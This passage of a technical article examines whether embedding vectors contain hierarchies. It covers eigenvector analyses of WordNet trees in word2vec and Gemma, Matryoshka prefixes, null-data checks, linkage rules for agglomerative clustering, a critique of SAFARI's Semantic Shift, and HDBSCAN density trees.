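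An eigenvector of the table assigns a number to each word. If we replace each number with the sum of all seven, weighted by the entries in that word's row, the whole list is only multiplied by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Word2vec embeddings approximately consist of the leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the words differ most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The four leading eigenvectors in this example are as follows.

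| | Same sign throughout | Plants against animals | Flower against tree | Bird against fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 3.47 | 2.71 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| organism | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.71 | 0 |
| bird | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.28 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.71 |

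The first eigenvector varies only with a word's depth in the tree. The second separates the two main branches, and the next two make the finer splits. The other three, with eigenvalues of 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, mostly contrast words at different depths.

The zeros follow from symmetry. Every word outside the pair is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so their opposite numbers cancel. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because the words in each word's own branch all contribute with the same sign, while those in the distant branch contribute only weakly with the opposite sign. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for symmetric trees of any depth, provided M is positive and keeps falling with distance. Irregular trees, such as most of WordNet, follow the pattern only approximately.

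Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. In real data, an eigenvector might therefore separate "flower" and "bird" from "tree" and "fish", which looks meaningless. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues therefore have to be examined together.

If the seven words instead formed a star tree, with every pair two steps apart, the eigenvalues would be 2.97 once and 1.80 six times, so the splits would have no order. A gradual scale is harder to tell from a hierarchy. For words ranging evenly from freezing to boiling, the second eigenvector separates cold from hot and later ones make finer distinctions, even though the scale has no branches. Identifying a hierarchy therefore requires checking for gaps between the groups as well as the order of the eigenvectors.

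### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of 15 nouns from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. For each tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors that the formula predicts with those of the actual table of dot products between the embeddings:

g(k) = (1/k) × the sum of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² over all i and j from 1 to k

The vectors uᵢ are the observed eigenvectors and vⱼ the predicted ones. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for a random set. Mixing eigenvectors within a set does not change the score, because it compares whole sets.

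One control gave the tree's positions vectors from random words in the vocabulary. A stricter control kept the 15 vectors and their pairwise similarities but shuffled which word had which vector. Both the word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predictions better than either control, for roots as different as "organism" and "cognition". Only 21 roots had enough descendants for 15-word trees. With seven-word trees, there were 144 roots, and most still matched the predictions better than the stricter control.

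Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training them on text, so the word2vec comparison tests the assumption that word counts follow WordNet distance, but not word2vec's training. Gemma provides stronger evidence because it learned its vectors by predicting text. The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, but still better than for the controls.

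These results partly answer the objection of Golechha and colleagues. If the embeddings were merely nearly at right angles to one another, their similarities would not reflect the tree, and shuffling the words would make no difference. The match also held without whitening, so whitening did not create it. This supports the claim that some embeddings contain nested similarities.

The results do not make the right angles good evidence of a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart found them in artificial vectors built only from f(d), so a language model can produce them without a special mechanism for hierarchy. Their control for this part replaced parents with random concepts, and unrelated vectors would fail that test too.

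The theory also doesn't identify which word includes which, because WordNet distance and M are both the same in either direction. This fits Gangloff's finding that concept vectors reflect closeness but not inclusion. Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words as far as they could and chose trees already in WordNet. A match therefore shows that these embeddings are compatible with a known hierarchy, but an unsupervised method might still return a different one.

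### Coarse distinctions in Matryoshka embeddings

Matryoshka embeddings stay useful when shortened to a prefix, such as the first 64 or 128 numbers, so a hierarchy might also affect the order of the numbers. A short prefix can hold only limited information, so it probably captures the broadest distinctions, while later numbers add finer ones.

Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, tested this on three encoders with 137 to 600 million parameters, using concepts from Wikipedia and subject categories from arXiv. They found each concept's ten nearest neighbours and measured how many shared its label in a reference taxonomy. They compared each prefix (the first numbers in a vector) with two controls of the same length. One shuffled the numbers before shortening the vectors, and the other kept the last numbers instead of the first.

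The prefixes beat both controls, mainly at short lengths. Against the shuffled vectors, they won 42 of 50 comparisons for Nomic, 50 of 55 for jina-v3 and 49 of 55 for Qwen3. At full length, all three vectors contain the same numbers, so no method could win. Kim and Joe report probabilities below one in a million of getting results this lopsided by chance. They calculated these probabilities as if the comparisons were independent, but the prefixes overlap and share the same concepts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

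The controls show that the early numbers contain more information about categories. It is less clear that coarse distinctions come first, since a prefix that was better at every level would give the same result. Kim and Joe also measured how strongly labels separate the vectors at each depth of the taxonomy. For Nomic on Wikipedia, the share of variance explained rose from 0.058 at the top level to 0.364 at the third. But the number of labels also rose, from 33 to 7,124, which by itself increases this share, and Kim and Joe advise against comparing its size across levels. A stronger test would find the prefix length at which each level's labels become recognisable and check whether broader levels need shorter prefixes.

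Kim and Joe used a measure that needs no training to identify the more general of two concepts. It was correct for 69.1% of parent-child pairs and 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. For siblings, the result was 50.0%, as expected when neither concept is more general. This suggests that some embeddings contain information about which concept is more general, as well as how close the concepts are. However, general concepts may also have shorter or more common names, and comparing the measure with name length and frequency would show how much the embeddings add.

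Kim and Joe then built a probe called PEEL, which converts each embedding into 128 non-negative numbers. Its training pushes every number for a parent to be no larger than the matching number for its child. The score for treating i as the parent of j adds up the violations:

v(i, j) = Σₖ max(0, fₖ(i) − fₖ(j))²

An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total violation, and a further step can add extra parents. The probe was trained on 80% of the known parent-child pairs in the Wikipedia taxonomy, so PEEL is not ontology-free. When applied to arXiv, the probe used no arXiv pairs but still relied on the Wikipedia training. It scored 0.931 there on a measure of overall structural similarity but recovered only 18 of the 60 parent-child links exactly.

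PEEL's trees also change greatly with prefix length. The trees from prefixes of 64 and 768 numbers had only 1.8% of their combined links in common, and those from 512 and 768 numbers had 17.8%. Across the five lengths compared, 99% of concepts changed parents. These results cast doubt on the idea that shorter prefixes give a coarser view of the same hierarchy, since the trees should then largely agree about the upper branches. Kim and Joe regard the trees as complementary hierarchies, but such large changes could equally be a sign of instability.

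### A check to run before building the tree

The check should use the vectors that will go into the tree, because a result for unembedding vectors can't be assumed to hold for activations, or vice versa. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that differences between concepts lie mainly in the directions of greatest variance in unembedding vectors, but mainly in directions with little variance in a model's activations. In most of the models tested, the leading directions of the activations had more to do with grammar. Reducing activations with PCA could therefore remove the directions that distinguish concepts.

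It is also better to check one domain at a time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that hierarchical information occupies a small part of the space, and that different domains mostly use different parts. Mixing animals with professions could hide both hierarchies or produce a tree that only separates the two domains.

To check for a hierarchy, one can centre the vectors, compute the table of dot products between all items, and find its leading eigenvectors. Whitening the vectors with the items' own covariance makes the main eigenvalues equal, which erases the order of the splits. Nava and Wyart avoided this by whitening over Gemma's full vocabulary before selecting their words.

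The next step is to look for gaps by sorting the items by their values on an eigenvector, finding the best division into two groups, and calculating how much of the variance that division explains. It explains about 64% for a bell-shaped spread, 75% for an even spread, and close to 100% for two tight groups. Repeating the calculation within each group shows whether there are further gaps, which a hierarchy needs. If the hierarchy has many main branches, the values may form several clumps instead of two.

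The embeddings also need to be compared with suitable null data. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses random points with the same covariance as the embeddings, which keeps the unequal spread across directions but removes the groups. Because the covariance matches, the eigenvalues are about the same, so the comparison has to use another measure, such as the gaps or a direct measure of how tree-like the distances are.

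One such measure takes four items, divides them into two pairs in all three possible ways, and each time adds the distances within the two pairs. If the distances fit a tree exactly, the two largest sums are equal. For "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck" in the table of six words given earlier, the sums are 0.24, 1.40 and 1.42, so the distances nearly fit a tree. For "cat", "sparrow", "jaguar" and "truck", they are 0.66, 0.96 and 1.24, a much worse fit. Half the difference between the two largest sums is called δ, and dividing the largest δ by the largest distance between any two items gives a score for the whole set. Points along a line also fit a tree exactly, so this measure cannot replace the search for gaps.

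A hierarchy above the level of small groups requires a separate test. This test clusters the items into many small groups and compares the groups' centres with random points that have the same covariance. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, the centres' δ scores in four clusterings ranged from 1.8 standard deviations below the null average to 1.4 above it, which left the question of a hierarchy undecided. But in the clusterings with 800 and 1,000 groups, the centres' intrinsic dimension was only about 0.3 times that of their null data, a difference of more than 40 standard deviations. So embeddings can differ greatly from random data without showing a detectable hierarchy.

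The covariance estimate needs enough points, and those four clusterings had at least twice as many centres as dimensions. With fewer centres, it is safer to reduce the dimensions first. One or two hundred null data sets are enough to see whether the real value lies outside their usual range. With a Matryoshka encoder, one can also check, without a reference taxonomy, whether groups from the full vectors fit inside groups from a short prefix more often than inside groups from random sets of numbers of the same length.

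| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Neither the items nor the group centres differ from the null data | Stop, and do not interpret a tree |
| The items form groups, but their centres are no more tree-like than the null data | Report flat groups |
| The values on the leading eigenvectors spread evenly, without gaps | Describe a scale or a map |
| Gaps appear within the main branches, and the centres are more tree-like than the null data | Build the tree and test its stability |

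A result that appears only after whitening should also be a reason to stop until another encoder or correction confirms it. Right angles between categories should not affect the decision.

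## Building a tree by merging the nearest groups

Once the vectors have passed these checks, the usual way to build a tree is to repeatedly merge the two nearest groups. The result depends on the linkage, which is the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. A single ambiguous word can make two linkage rules produce different trees. In late 2025, Sun and colleagues published SAFARI, an extension of this procedure that is meant to detect the merges at which a group takes on a broader meaning.

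### Four linkage rules

After each merge, the algorithm needs the distance from the new group to every other group. The rule for calculating this distance is called the linkage. *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms* (Müllner, 2011) covers the seven most common linkages, including the four below. Group A has n items, group B has m, and d(a, b) is the distance between item a in A and item b in B. A group's centre is the average of its vectors.

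| Linkage | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|
| Single | The smallest d(a, b) |
| Complete | The largest d(a, b) |
| Average | The sum of all d(a, b), divided by nm |
| Ward | nm/(n + m) times the squared straight-line distance between the centres |

At each step, Ward's rule makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance from the items to their groups' centres. Many programs use the square root of twice this increase as the merge height, which doesn't change the order of the merges.

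A program doesn't have to return to the individual items after each merge. When groups I and J merge, a formula by Lance and Williams gives the new group's distance to any other group K from distances already in the table:

D(I ∪ J, K) = α D(I, K) + α′ D(J, K) + β D(I, J) + γ |D(I, K) − D(J, K)|

The coefficients determine the linkage. Single linkage uses α = α′ = ½, β = 0 and γ = −½, and complete linkage differs only in using γ = +½. In the earlier table of six words, "jaguar" is 0.26 from "car" and 0.36 from "truck". After "car" and "truck" merge, its distance to the pair is 0.31 − 0.05 = 0.26 under single linkage and 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36 under complete linkage. Average linkage sets β and γ to 0 and weights the two old distances by group size, which gives 0.31. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), about 20 algorithms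 now fit this formula or its extensions.

Ward's rule requires straight-line (Euclidean) distances. According to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, Ward gives incorrect results with other distances, and users must check a precomputed table themselves. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so users can simply scale the embeddings to length 1 and give SciPy the vectors instead of a table of cosine distances. SciPy's default is single linkage, which is rarely the best choice for embeddings.

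### The same six words under each rule

The table below gives the merge heights for the six words. The Ward column uses the quantity defined above. For two single items of length 1, this quantity equals their cosine distance.

| Merge | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10, cat and dog | 0.10, cat and dog | 0.10, cat and dog | 0.10, cat and dog |
| Second | 0.14, car and truck | 0.14, car and truck | 0.14, car and truck | 0.14, car and truck |
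| Third | 0.26, jaguar joins the vehicles | 0.34, sparrow joins cat and dog | 0.31, jaguar joins the vehicles | 0.37, jaguar joins the vehicles |
| Fourth | 0.28, cat and dog join jaguar and the vehicles | 0.36, jaguar joins the vehicles | 0.32, sparrow joins cat and dog | 0.39, sparrow joins cat and dog |
| Fifth | 0.30, sparrow joins the rest | 0.74, the two groups merge | 0.59, the two groups merge | 1.26, the two groups merge |

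Average, complete and Ward linkage all end with two groups of three. Single linkage never forms a group of cat, dog and sparrow:

```
0.30  all six
      ├── 0.28  cat, dog, jaguar, car, truck
      │         ├── 0.10  cat, dog
      │         └── 0.26  jaguar, car, truck
      │                   ├── jaguar
      │                   └── 0.14  car, truck
      └── sparrow
```

"Jaguar" causes the difference. Under single linkage, two items share a group at height h whenever a chain of items connects them and each step in the chain is at most h. "Cat" and "car" are 0.70 apart, but "jaguar" is 0.28 from one and 0.26 from the other, so "cat" and "car" share a group at 0.28. Without "jaguar", single linkage would add "sparrow" to the other animals at 0.30 and join the animals to the vehicles only at 0.60.

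This effect, called chaining, is common in real text. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* compares two trees of the same 30 news documents. In the single-linkage tree, the last eleven merges each add only one or two documents to a growing chain, while the last merge in the complete-linkage tree joins groups of 16 and 14. Chaining can easily occur in embeddings because ambiguous words and hubs lie close to items that have little to do with each other. Some density-based methods still form chains but make sparse regions harder to cross.

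Complete linkage has the opposite weakness, because one distant member can keep a group from merging with its natural neighbours. For example, five points might lie on a line at 0, 3, 4.2, 5 and 6.1. The points at 4.2 and 5 merge first, and 6.1 joins them. The point at 3 is only 1.2 from the nearest member of that group but 3.1 from the farthest, so complete linkage pairs it with the outlier at 0, at a height of 3. Average linkage merges the point at 3 with the group of three at a height of 2.1 and adds the outlier last.

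Ward's rule depends strongly on group size. Adding one item to a group of 100 whose centre is one unit away raises the total within-group sum of squares by 0.99, while merging two groups of 100 whose centres are one unit apart raises it by 50. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, note that Ward's trees are more balanced and that this is often useful. The balance is a drawback if the real categories differ greatly in size, since Ward's rule may attach stray items to distant groups before it joins the two halves of a large category.

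Average linkage is a sensible first choice for embeddings because no single pair of items determines a merge. However, it depends on the sizes of the distances, while single and complete linkage use only their order. For example, replacing cosine distance with its square root can change an average-linkage tree but doesn't change the groups in the other two. If different linkage rules produce different trees, the cause may be an item, such as "jaguar", that belongs in both of two branches.

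Ties also cause arbitrary differences. If two pairs of groups are equally close, SciPy and MATLAB may merge different pairs first. Removing exact duplicates prevents the most common ties.

### Time and memory

The size of the table of distances is usually the main limit, since N items have N(N − 1)/2 distances between them. At 8 bytes per distance, 20,000 items need 1.6 gigabytes, 100,000 need 40 gigabytes, and the three million word2vec entries that Trost and Klakow grouped would need 36 terabytes. Müllner's tests of most linkages stopped at 20,000 points because the computer had only 4 gigabytes of memory.

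Searching the whole table before every merge takes time proportional to N³, so ten times as many items take a thousand times as long. For single, complete, average and Ward linkage, faster algorithms reduce this to N². One of them, the nearest-neighbour chain, starts from any item and moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that item's nearest neighbour, until it reaches two items that are nearest to each other. From "jaguar", it moves to "car" and then to "truck", whose nearest neighbour is "car", so it merges "car" and "truck".

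The shortcut is safe under these linkages because no later merge could bring another group closer to either member of the pair. The algorithm finds the merges out of order and sorts them by height at the end. Single linkage has a method that needs even less memory, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every item. This method uses each distance once, so a program can compute distances as needed instead of storing them.

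Ward's method can also work from the vectors and group centres, which takes memory proportional to N, although SciPy's version stores the full table. Murtagh and Contreras mention that chemists commonly applied Ward's method to a few hundred thousand molecules. For larger collections, one can form many small groups first and build the tree from their centres, but building the tree then can't fix a mistake inside a small group.

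Centroid linkage merges the groups whose centres are closest. The textbook page *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* treats it as a basic assumption that merge heights never fall as the tree grows, but centroid linkage can break this. Suppose three vectors of length 1 are all at a cosine distance of 0.50 from each other. Two of them merge at 0.50, but their centre is only 0.42 from the third, so the next merge is at 0.42. Such an inversion makes it unclear which groups a cut between 0.42 and 0.50 should return. It also rules out the nearest-neighbour chain, so SciPy's centroid linkage takes time proportional to N³. The running time of Müllner's own algorithm for this case grew only with N² in his tests.

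### Choosing a cut from the merge heights

A post on R-bloggers (2014) describes the common shortcut of cutting a tree inside the largest gap between successive merge heights. Merges below the gap are supposed to join items of one kind, and merges above it are supposed to join different kinds. Average linkage on the six words gives heights of 0.10, 0.14, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.59. The largest gap, 0.27, is between the last two, and a cut there gives the two groups of three. With single linkage, the largest gap is between 0.14 and 0.26, and a cut there gives four groups, with "jaguar" and "sparrow" on their own.

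The rule can also produce groups where there are none. Eight points at the integers from 0 to 7 are evenly spaced, but if average linkage breaks ties from left to right, it merges them into pairs at a height of 1, groups of four at 2 and the whole set at 4. The largest gap is between 2 and 4, so the rule gives two groups. Heights tend to grow faster near the root because the groups there are larger, and the effect is stronger under Ward's rule. A large gap therefore needs to be compared with the gaps in suitable null data.

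Cutting at one height also works well only if equally specific kinds merge at similar heights in every branch. If breeds of dog lie much closer together than kinds of furniture, a cut that separates the breeds will split the furniture into single items. In *Weakest link pruning of a dendrogram*, Ge and Tibshirani (2022) propose choosing groups at different heights instead. Their method starts from single items and repeatedly collapses the branch that adds the least looseness per group removed. Looseness is the sum of squared distances between all pairs of items in the same group.

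Their simplest example clusters five numbers, 0, 1, 3, 10 and 13, with average linkage. A level cut into three groups gives {0, 1, 3}, {10} and {13}, with a looseness of 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Their method gives {0, 1}, {3} and {10, 13}, with a looseness of 1 + 9 = 10. But the level cut does better on the more usual measure, the sum of squared distances from each item to its group's centre, which is 4.67 for the level cut and 5.00 for their method. Looseness counts every pair within a group, so it penalises large groups heavily, and much of the method's advantage probably comes from splitting them.

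Ge and Tibshirani's method reduced their measure by a median of 51% in 200 random data sets without groups and 8.5% in 200 data sets with well-separated groups. The position of the cut seems to matter most when the data have little group structure. For a hierarchy, it is usually better to keep the whole tree and mark the merges that deserve attention, which is also SAFARI's aim.

### How SAFARI marks a change of meaning

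Sun and colleagues start from the idea that a word's neighbours determine its meaning. For example, "Apple" means the company when it is near "Mac" and "IBM", and the fruit when it is near "juice" and "banana". They define a semantic field as a set of vectors within a chosen cosine distance of a central vector, and they represent it by its span, which is all the vectors one can make by scaling and adding its members.

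SAFARI describes the span using singular value decomposition, which produces perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a singular value σᵢ. The square of σᵢ is the sum of the squared dot products of the group's vectors with vᵢ, so a large value means that the group extends far in that direction. Adding "Coke" to a group that contains "Coca-Cola" changes these values little, because the two vectors point almost the same way. The singular values are essential because once a group has as many independent vectors as the space has dimensions, its span is the entire space and no longer distinguishes it from any other large group.

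The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Put each vector in its own group.
2. Merge the two groups whose centres have the smallest cosine distance.
3. Compute the Semantic Shift between the larger of the two old groups and the merged group.
4. Mark the merged group as a new semantic field if the shift exceeds a threshold based on recent merges.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one group remains.

The formula for the shift is

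shift = Σᵢ |σᵢ − σ̃ᵢ| · d(vᵢ, ṽᵢ*)

Here σᵢ and vᵢ are a singular value and its direction in the larger group before the merge, σ̃ᵢ is the merged group's singular value, and ṽᵢ* is the merged group's direction nearest to vᵢ. A direction contributes only if both its singular value and its orientation change. The decomposition can return either v or −v for the same direction, so a program has to treat the two as equal, or it will compute large shifts for directions that haven't changed.

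The threshold is μ + 3τ, where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the shifts in a sliding window of recent merges. If recent shifts average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, SAFARI marks a merge only if its shift is above 4.0. Sun and colleagues use a moving threshold because shifts grow as the groups grow, so a fixed threshold would mark mostly late merges.

In the example with 11 terms, the algorithm first merges "MacBook Air" and "MacBook Pro" and leaves the group unmarked. When "Apple" joins them, it marks the group as a field for the company. Later merges form a broader field of IT companies. According to the example, the threshold then prevents these companies from merging with a group of basketball terms, but the published algorithm has no step that prevents a merge. It marks each group or leaves it unmarked, and continues until one group is left.

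So SAFARI's tree is a centroid-linkage tree with cosine distance, and Semantic Shift affects only the marks on it. On the six words, centroid linkage gives the same groups as average linkage, with merges at heights of 0.10, 0.14, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.50. It can also produce inversions, as it did in the earlier example of three equally distant vectors.

The threshold has weak support. If the shifts were independent and followed a bell curve, about 13 in every 10,000 merges would exceed it by chance, and a skewed distribution can produce more. Sun and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3.0 and chose 3.0 because it gave the most even shifts. Their standard deviation divided by their mean was 3.75, down from 4.42 with a multiplier of 2.5. Since 3.0 was the largest value tried and the measure was still improving, a larger one might have made the shifts more even. Evenness also does not show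 whether the marked groups are meaningful.

The paper's appendix also describes a different window, which repeatedly splits the sequence of shifts into segments until each is balanced or reaches a minimum size. Someone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

### The tests on news and images

Sun and colleagues tested the hierarchy on two collections. For AG-News, a large set of news articles, they embedded the names of people, organisations and other entities with BLINK, an encoder that links names to encyclopaedia entries. For MIT-States, they embedded about 53,000 photographs of objects in various states with CLIP, an encoder for images and text. They then compared the groups with four-level reference hierarchies. They reported that impurity was highest for the most specific labels and lowest for the broadest throughout the merging, and took this as evidence that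 SAFARI finds coherent groups at several levels.

The formula they print for impurity is

impurity = (1/l) Σᵢ [1 − the largest share of label class Lᵢ found in any one group]

where l is the number of label classes. A merge can never reduce the largest share, so this score can only fall or stay the same as the groups grow, and it reaches 0 when everything is in one group. Yet the text expects impurity to rise with merging and treats 0 as a perfect result. The average-linkage tree of six words shows the difference, with "cat", "dog", "sparrow" and "jaguar" labelled as animals and the other two as vehicles. The last column gives a different measure, which does rise with merging.

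| Stage | Impurity as printed | Share of items outside their group's commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Six single words | 0.625 | 0 |
| Four groups | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two groups of three | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| One group | 0 | 0.33 |

The published curves are hard to interpret because the formula and the text disagree. Under a measure like the one in the last column, the order of the levels would be weak evidence, because specific labels would score at least as high as broad ones in any tree, even a random one. Each specific label belongs to one broad label, so the most common broad label in a group covers at least as many items as the most common specific label. Under the printed formula, specific labels would tend to start with lower scores, since a class of 10 single items scores 0.90 and a class of 1,000 scores 0.999.

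Comparison trees would help with either measure, but Sun and colleagues didn't compare SAFARI with average linkage or a random tree. Their summary of experiments lists the baselines for both hierarchy tests as "N/A". Semantic Shift's marks don't change the merges, so a curve over the course of merging can't show whether Semantic Shift is useful either.

The AG-News test also relies on the label-filtered names and the Claude-written hierarchy described earlier. Claude labelled the names in batches and could see its earlier categories, so an odd category in an early batch could spread to later ones. The score measures agreement with one language model's classification of a filtered list. Standard measures of label agreement would be easier to interpret, but they would still depend on that classification.

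The classification results concern a different task, in which Sun and colleagues built one subspace for each class from labelled training data and assigned each test item to the nearest subspace. On text, this method scored 48.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 47.6% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. On images, it scored 60.5% against 62.1%. They reported no significance test for these small differences. The results suggest that subspaces retain information about known classes, but they are not evidence for the tree because the task involved no unsupervised merging.

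In the Sports class, American university basketball and football teams first formed separate groups and then merged into one group of university sports teams. National teams grouped by country and then by region. But horse-racing clubs and companies merged with famous racehorses thousands of steps after the American teams had merged, although horse racing is no more abstract than basketball. A narrow subject will merge late if its members are far apart. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy may not match human concepts.

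### The fast approximation mostly measures group size

The exact shift requires a new decomposition at every merge. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues multiply the largest singular value of the smaller group by that of the larger one:

approximate shift = σmax(smaller group) × σmax(larger group)

This ran 15 to 30 times faster across seven topic classes, with a reported average error below 0.01. For the Sports class of AG-News, the approximate and exact curves correlated at 0.92.

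The first factor comes from Weyl's theorem, which guarantees that no singular value can change by more than the smaller group's largest singular value, though the true change may be much smaller. The second factor is a proxy for the change in direction. Sun and colleagues argue that directions change more when the ratio between a group's largest and smallest singular values is high, then assume that the smallest values are similar across groups and drop them. For the main direction of a tight group, the opposite is more likely, because a large group whose vectors point in nearly the same direction should turn less when a few vectors join it.

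A short calculation shows what the product measures. If n vectors of length 1 all point in nearly the same direction, the sum of their squared dot products with that direction is about n, so the largest singular value is about √n. For a second tight group of m vectors, it is about √m. The approximate shift is therefore

√n × √m = √(nm)

This expression doesn't depend on the angle between the groups. Adding a single item to a group of 100 gives 10, and merging two groups of 100 gives 100, whether the groups are near-synonyms or unrelated. The result doesn't change much for looser groups. If the average cosine within each group, counting each vector with itself, is 0.5, the result still lies between 0.5√(nm) and √(nm).

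The next table compares the two formulas when a tight group of 25 joins a tight group of 100. The exact value counts only the direction in which the larger group extends.

| Angle between the groups | Exact shift | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 50 |
| 45° | 0.005 | 50 |
| 90° | 0 | 50 |

The approximation is 50 in every row, even when the two groups point the same way and the merge adds nothing new. The exact shift is zero at 90°, even though the new group is as unrelated as possible in this comparison. This is because the larger group's main direction and singular value don't change, and the formula doesn't include the new direction. Real groups extend in many directions, so their exact shifts will be larger than these, but the example shows that neither formula reliably measures a change of meaning.

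An average error below 0.01 is therefore surprising for vectors of length 1, because the approximation is always at least 1, while the exact shift is close to 0 when two near-duplicates merge. The error also depends on the length of the vectors, since doubling every vector doubles the exact shift but quadruples the approximation. The two formulas have different units, so the error has no clear meaning unless one knows the vectors' length and any rescaling.

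The correlation of 0.92 doesn't depend on units, but group size could explain much of it. Both quantities can rise sharply when two large groups merge, and a few sharp rises can dominate a correlation. Sun and colleagues describe clustering the 2,000 top entities, which allows only 1,999 merges, but the curves cover iterations 11,000 to 16,000. Either the curves come from a larger dataset, or the iterations count something other than merges.

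Anyone with the embeddings could easily test SAFARI's marks by computing √(nm) for each merge and applying the same moving threshold. If this marks nearly the same groups, Semantic Shift adds little information beyond group size. A second test would keep the tree fixed and compare the merges SAFARI marks with the same number chosen at random from groups of similar size. Readers who don't know which method chose each merge would judge whether it joins different kinds of thing. Until SAFARI does better than these simple alternatives, an average-linkage tree is just as well supported, and it is easier to interpret.

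## Building a tree from density, neighbour graphs or repeated splitting

Average linkage gives every item a place in the tree, including ambiguous words and stray documents. Density methods form groups where items lie close together and can leave the rest ungrouped. Neighbour-graph methods keep only the links between close neighbours, while splitting methods start with the whole collection and divide it repeatedly. These are often faster than merging, but they rely on stronger assumptions about what the groups look like.

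### Density trees

Density-based clustering treats the items as a sample from an unknown probability density f, which is high where items are plentiful. At a threshold λ, the groups are the connected parts of the region where f(x) ≥ λ. As the threshold falls, these parts grow and join but never split, so the groups at all thresholds form a density tree.

Suppose the density along a line has peaks of 0.30 and 0.20, with a valley of 0.05 between them. A threshold of 0.25 gives one group around the higher peak, 0.10 gives two groups, and 0.04 gives one group that covers both peaks. The groups can have any shape, because only the valley separates them.

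### How HDBSCAN builds the tree

HDBSCAN estimates a density tree from the distances between items. It extends DBSCAN, an older method that finds groups at a single density. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe the procedure, which has two main settings, a neighbour count k and a minimum group size m:

1. Find each item's core distance κ(x), the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. A small core distance indicates a dense region.
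2. Replace the distance between every two items with their mutual reachability distance, max{κ(x), κ(y), d(x, y)}.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree for the new distances.
4. Add its links from shortest to longest, merging groups along the way. This is single linkage on the new distances.
5. Condense the result, starting from the root. If a split leaves fewer than m items on one side, those items drop out and the rest continue as the same group. A split creates two new groups only if both sides have at least m items.
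6. If a flat set of groups is needed, select the groups that persist longest.

Mutual reachability makes chaining less likely. Items in dense regions keep roughly their original distances, while an isolated item ends up at least its core distance from every other item, so it is less likely to link separate groups. Many of the new distances are equal, because one large core distance can determine an item's distance to several neighbours. Gagolewski (2026) shows in *Lumbermark* that the same data can therefore have several minimum spanning trees, but that they all give the same groups at every height.

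A larger k smooths the density estimate, and a larger m removes small branches. *FISHDBC* (2019) mentions that HDBSCAN's developers suggest using the same number for both. A fixed m tends to keep more small branches as the collection grows. Gagolewski's method instead ties the minimum size to the number of items and groups. It also lets the user ask for a particular number of groups, which the usual HDBSCAN programs don't allow.

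The original HDBSCAN takes time proportional to the square of the number of points. McInnes and Healy's version avoids computing most of the distances and was about 100 times faster on 200,000 points. They tested it with 2 and 50 dimensions, so the speedup may be much smaller for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. Their shortcuts also only work with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out cosine distance. Straight-line distance between vectors scaled to length 1 gives the same tree as cosine distance, but with different heights.

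### Why six words are too few

Density estimates need enough items, as the earlier table of six words shows. With k = 2, each word's core distance is the distance to its second-nearest other word.

| | cat | dog | sparrow | jaguar | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word | dog, 0.10 | cat, 0.10 | cat, 0.30 | car, 0.26 | truck, 0.14 | car, 0.14 |
| Second-nearest word | jaguar, 0.28 | sparrow, 0.34 | dog, 0.34 | cat, 0.28 | jaguar, 0.26 | jaguar, 0.36 |
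| Core distance | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

"Cat" and "dog" are only 0.10 apart, but the core distance of "dog" raises their mutual reachability distance to 0.34. The first merge joins "jaguar", "car" and "cat" at 0.28. "Dog" and "sparrow" join them at 0.34, and "truck" joins at 0.36. The tree never separates animals from vehicles, and the ambiguous word, "jaguar", is in its densest part.

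This happens because the second-nearest neighbour of "cat" is outside its own kind. In general, a kind with k or fewer items can't form a dense region of its own, because each member's core distance is measured to an item outside the kind.

Adding many more animals and vehicles could correct the tree. Suppose that, with k = 5, most of these words have a core distance of about 0.15, while the fifth-nearest neighbour of "jaguar" is 0.33 away. The animals and vehicles would form two groups at about 0.15, and "jaguar" could not connect them below 0.33. Under ordinary single linkage, it would still connect them at 0.28. But if "jaguar" had five neighbours within 0.28, mutual reachability would also allow the merge at 0.28.

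### Selecting groups by persistence

HDBSCAN measures persistence on the scale λ = 1/distance, so that higher values mean higher density. For each group, it adds up how long every member stays:

stability = Σ (λ at which the item leaves − λ at which the group appears)

An item leaves a group when it drops out or when the group splits. The program works up from the smallest groups and keeps a parent if its stability is greater than the total stability of its selected descendants. Otherwise, it keeps the descendants.

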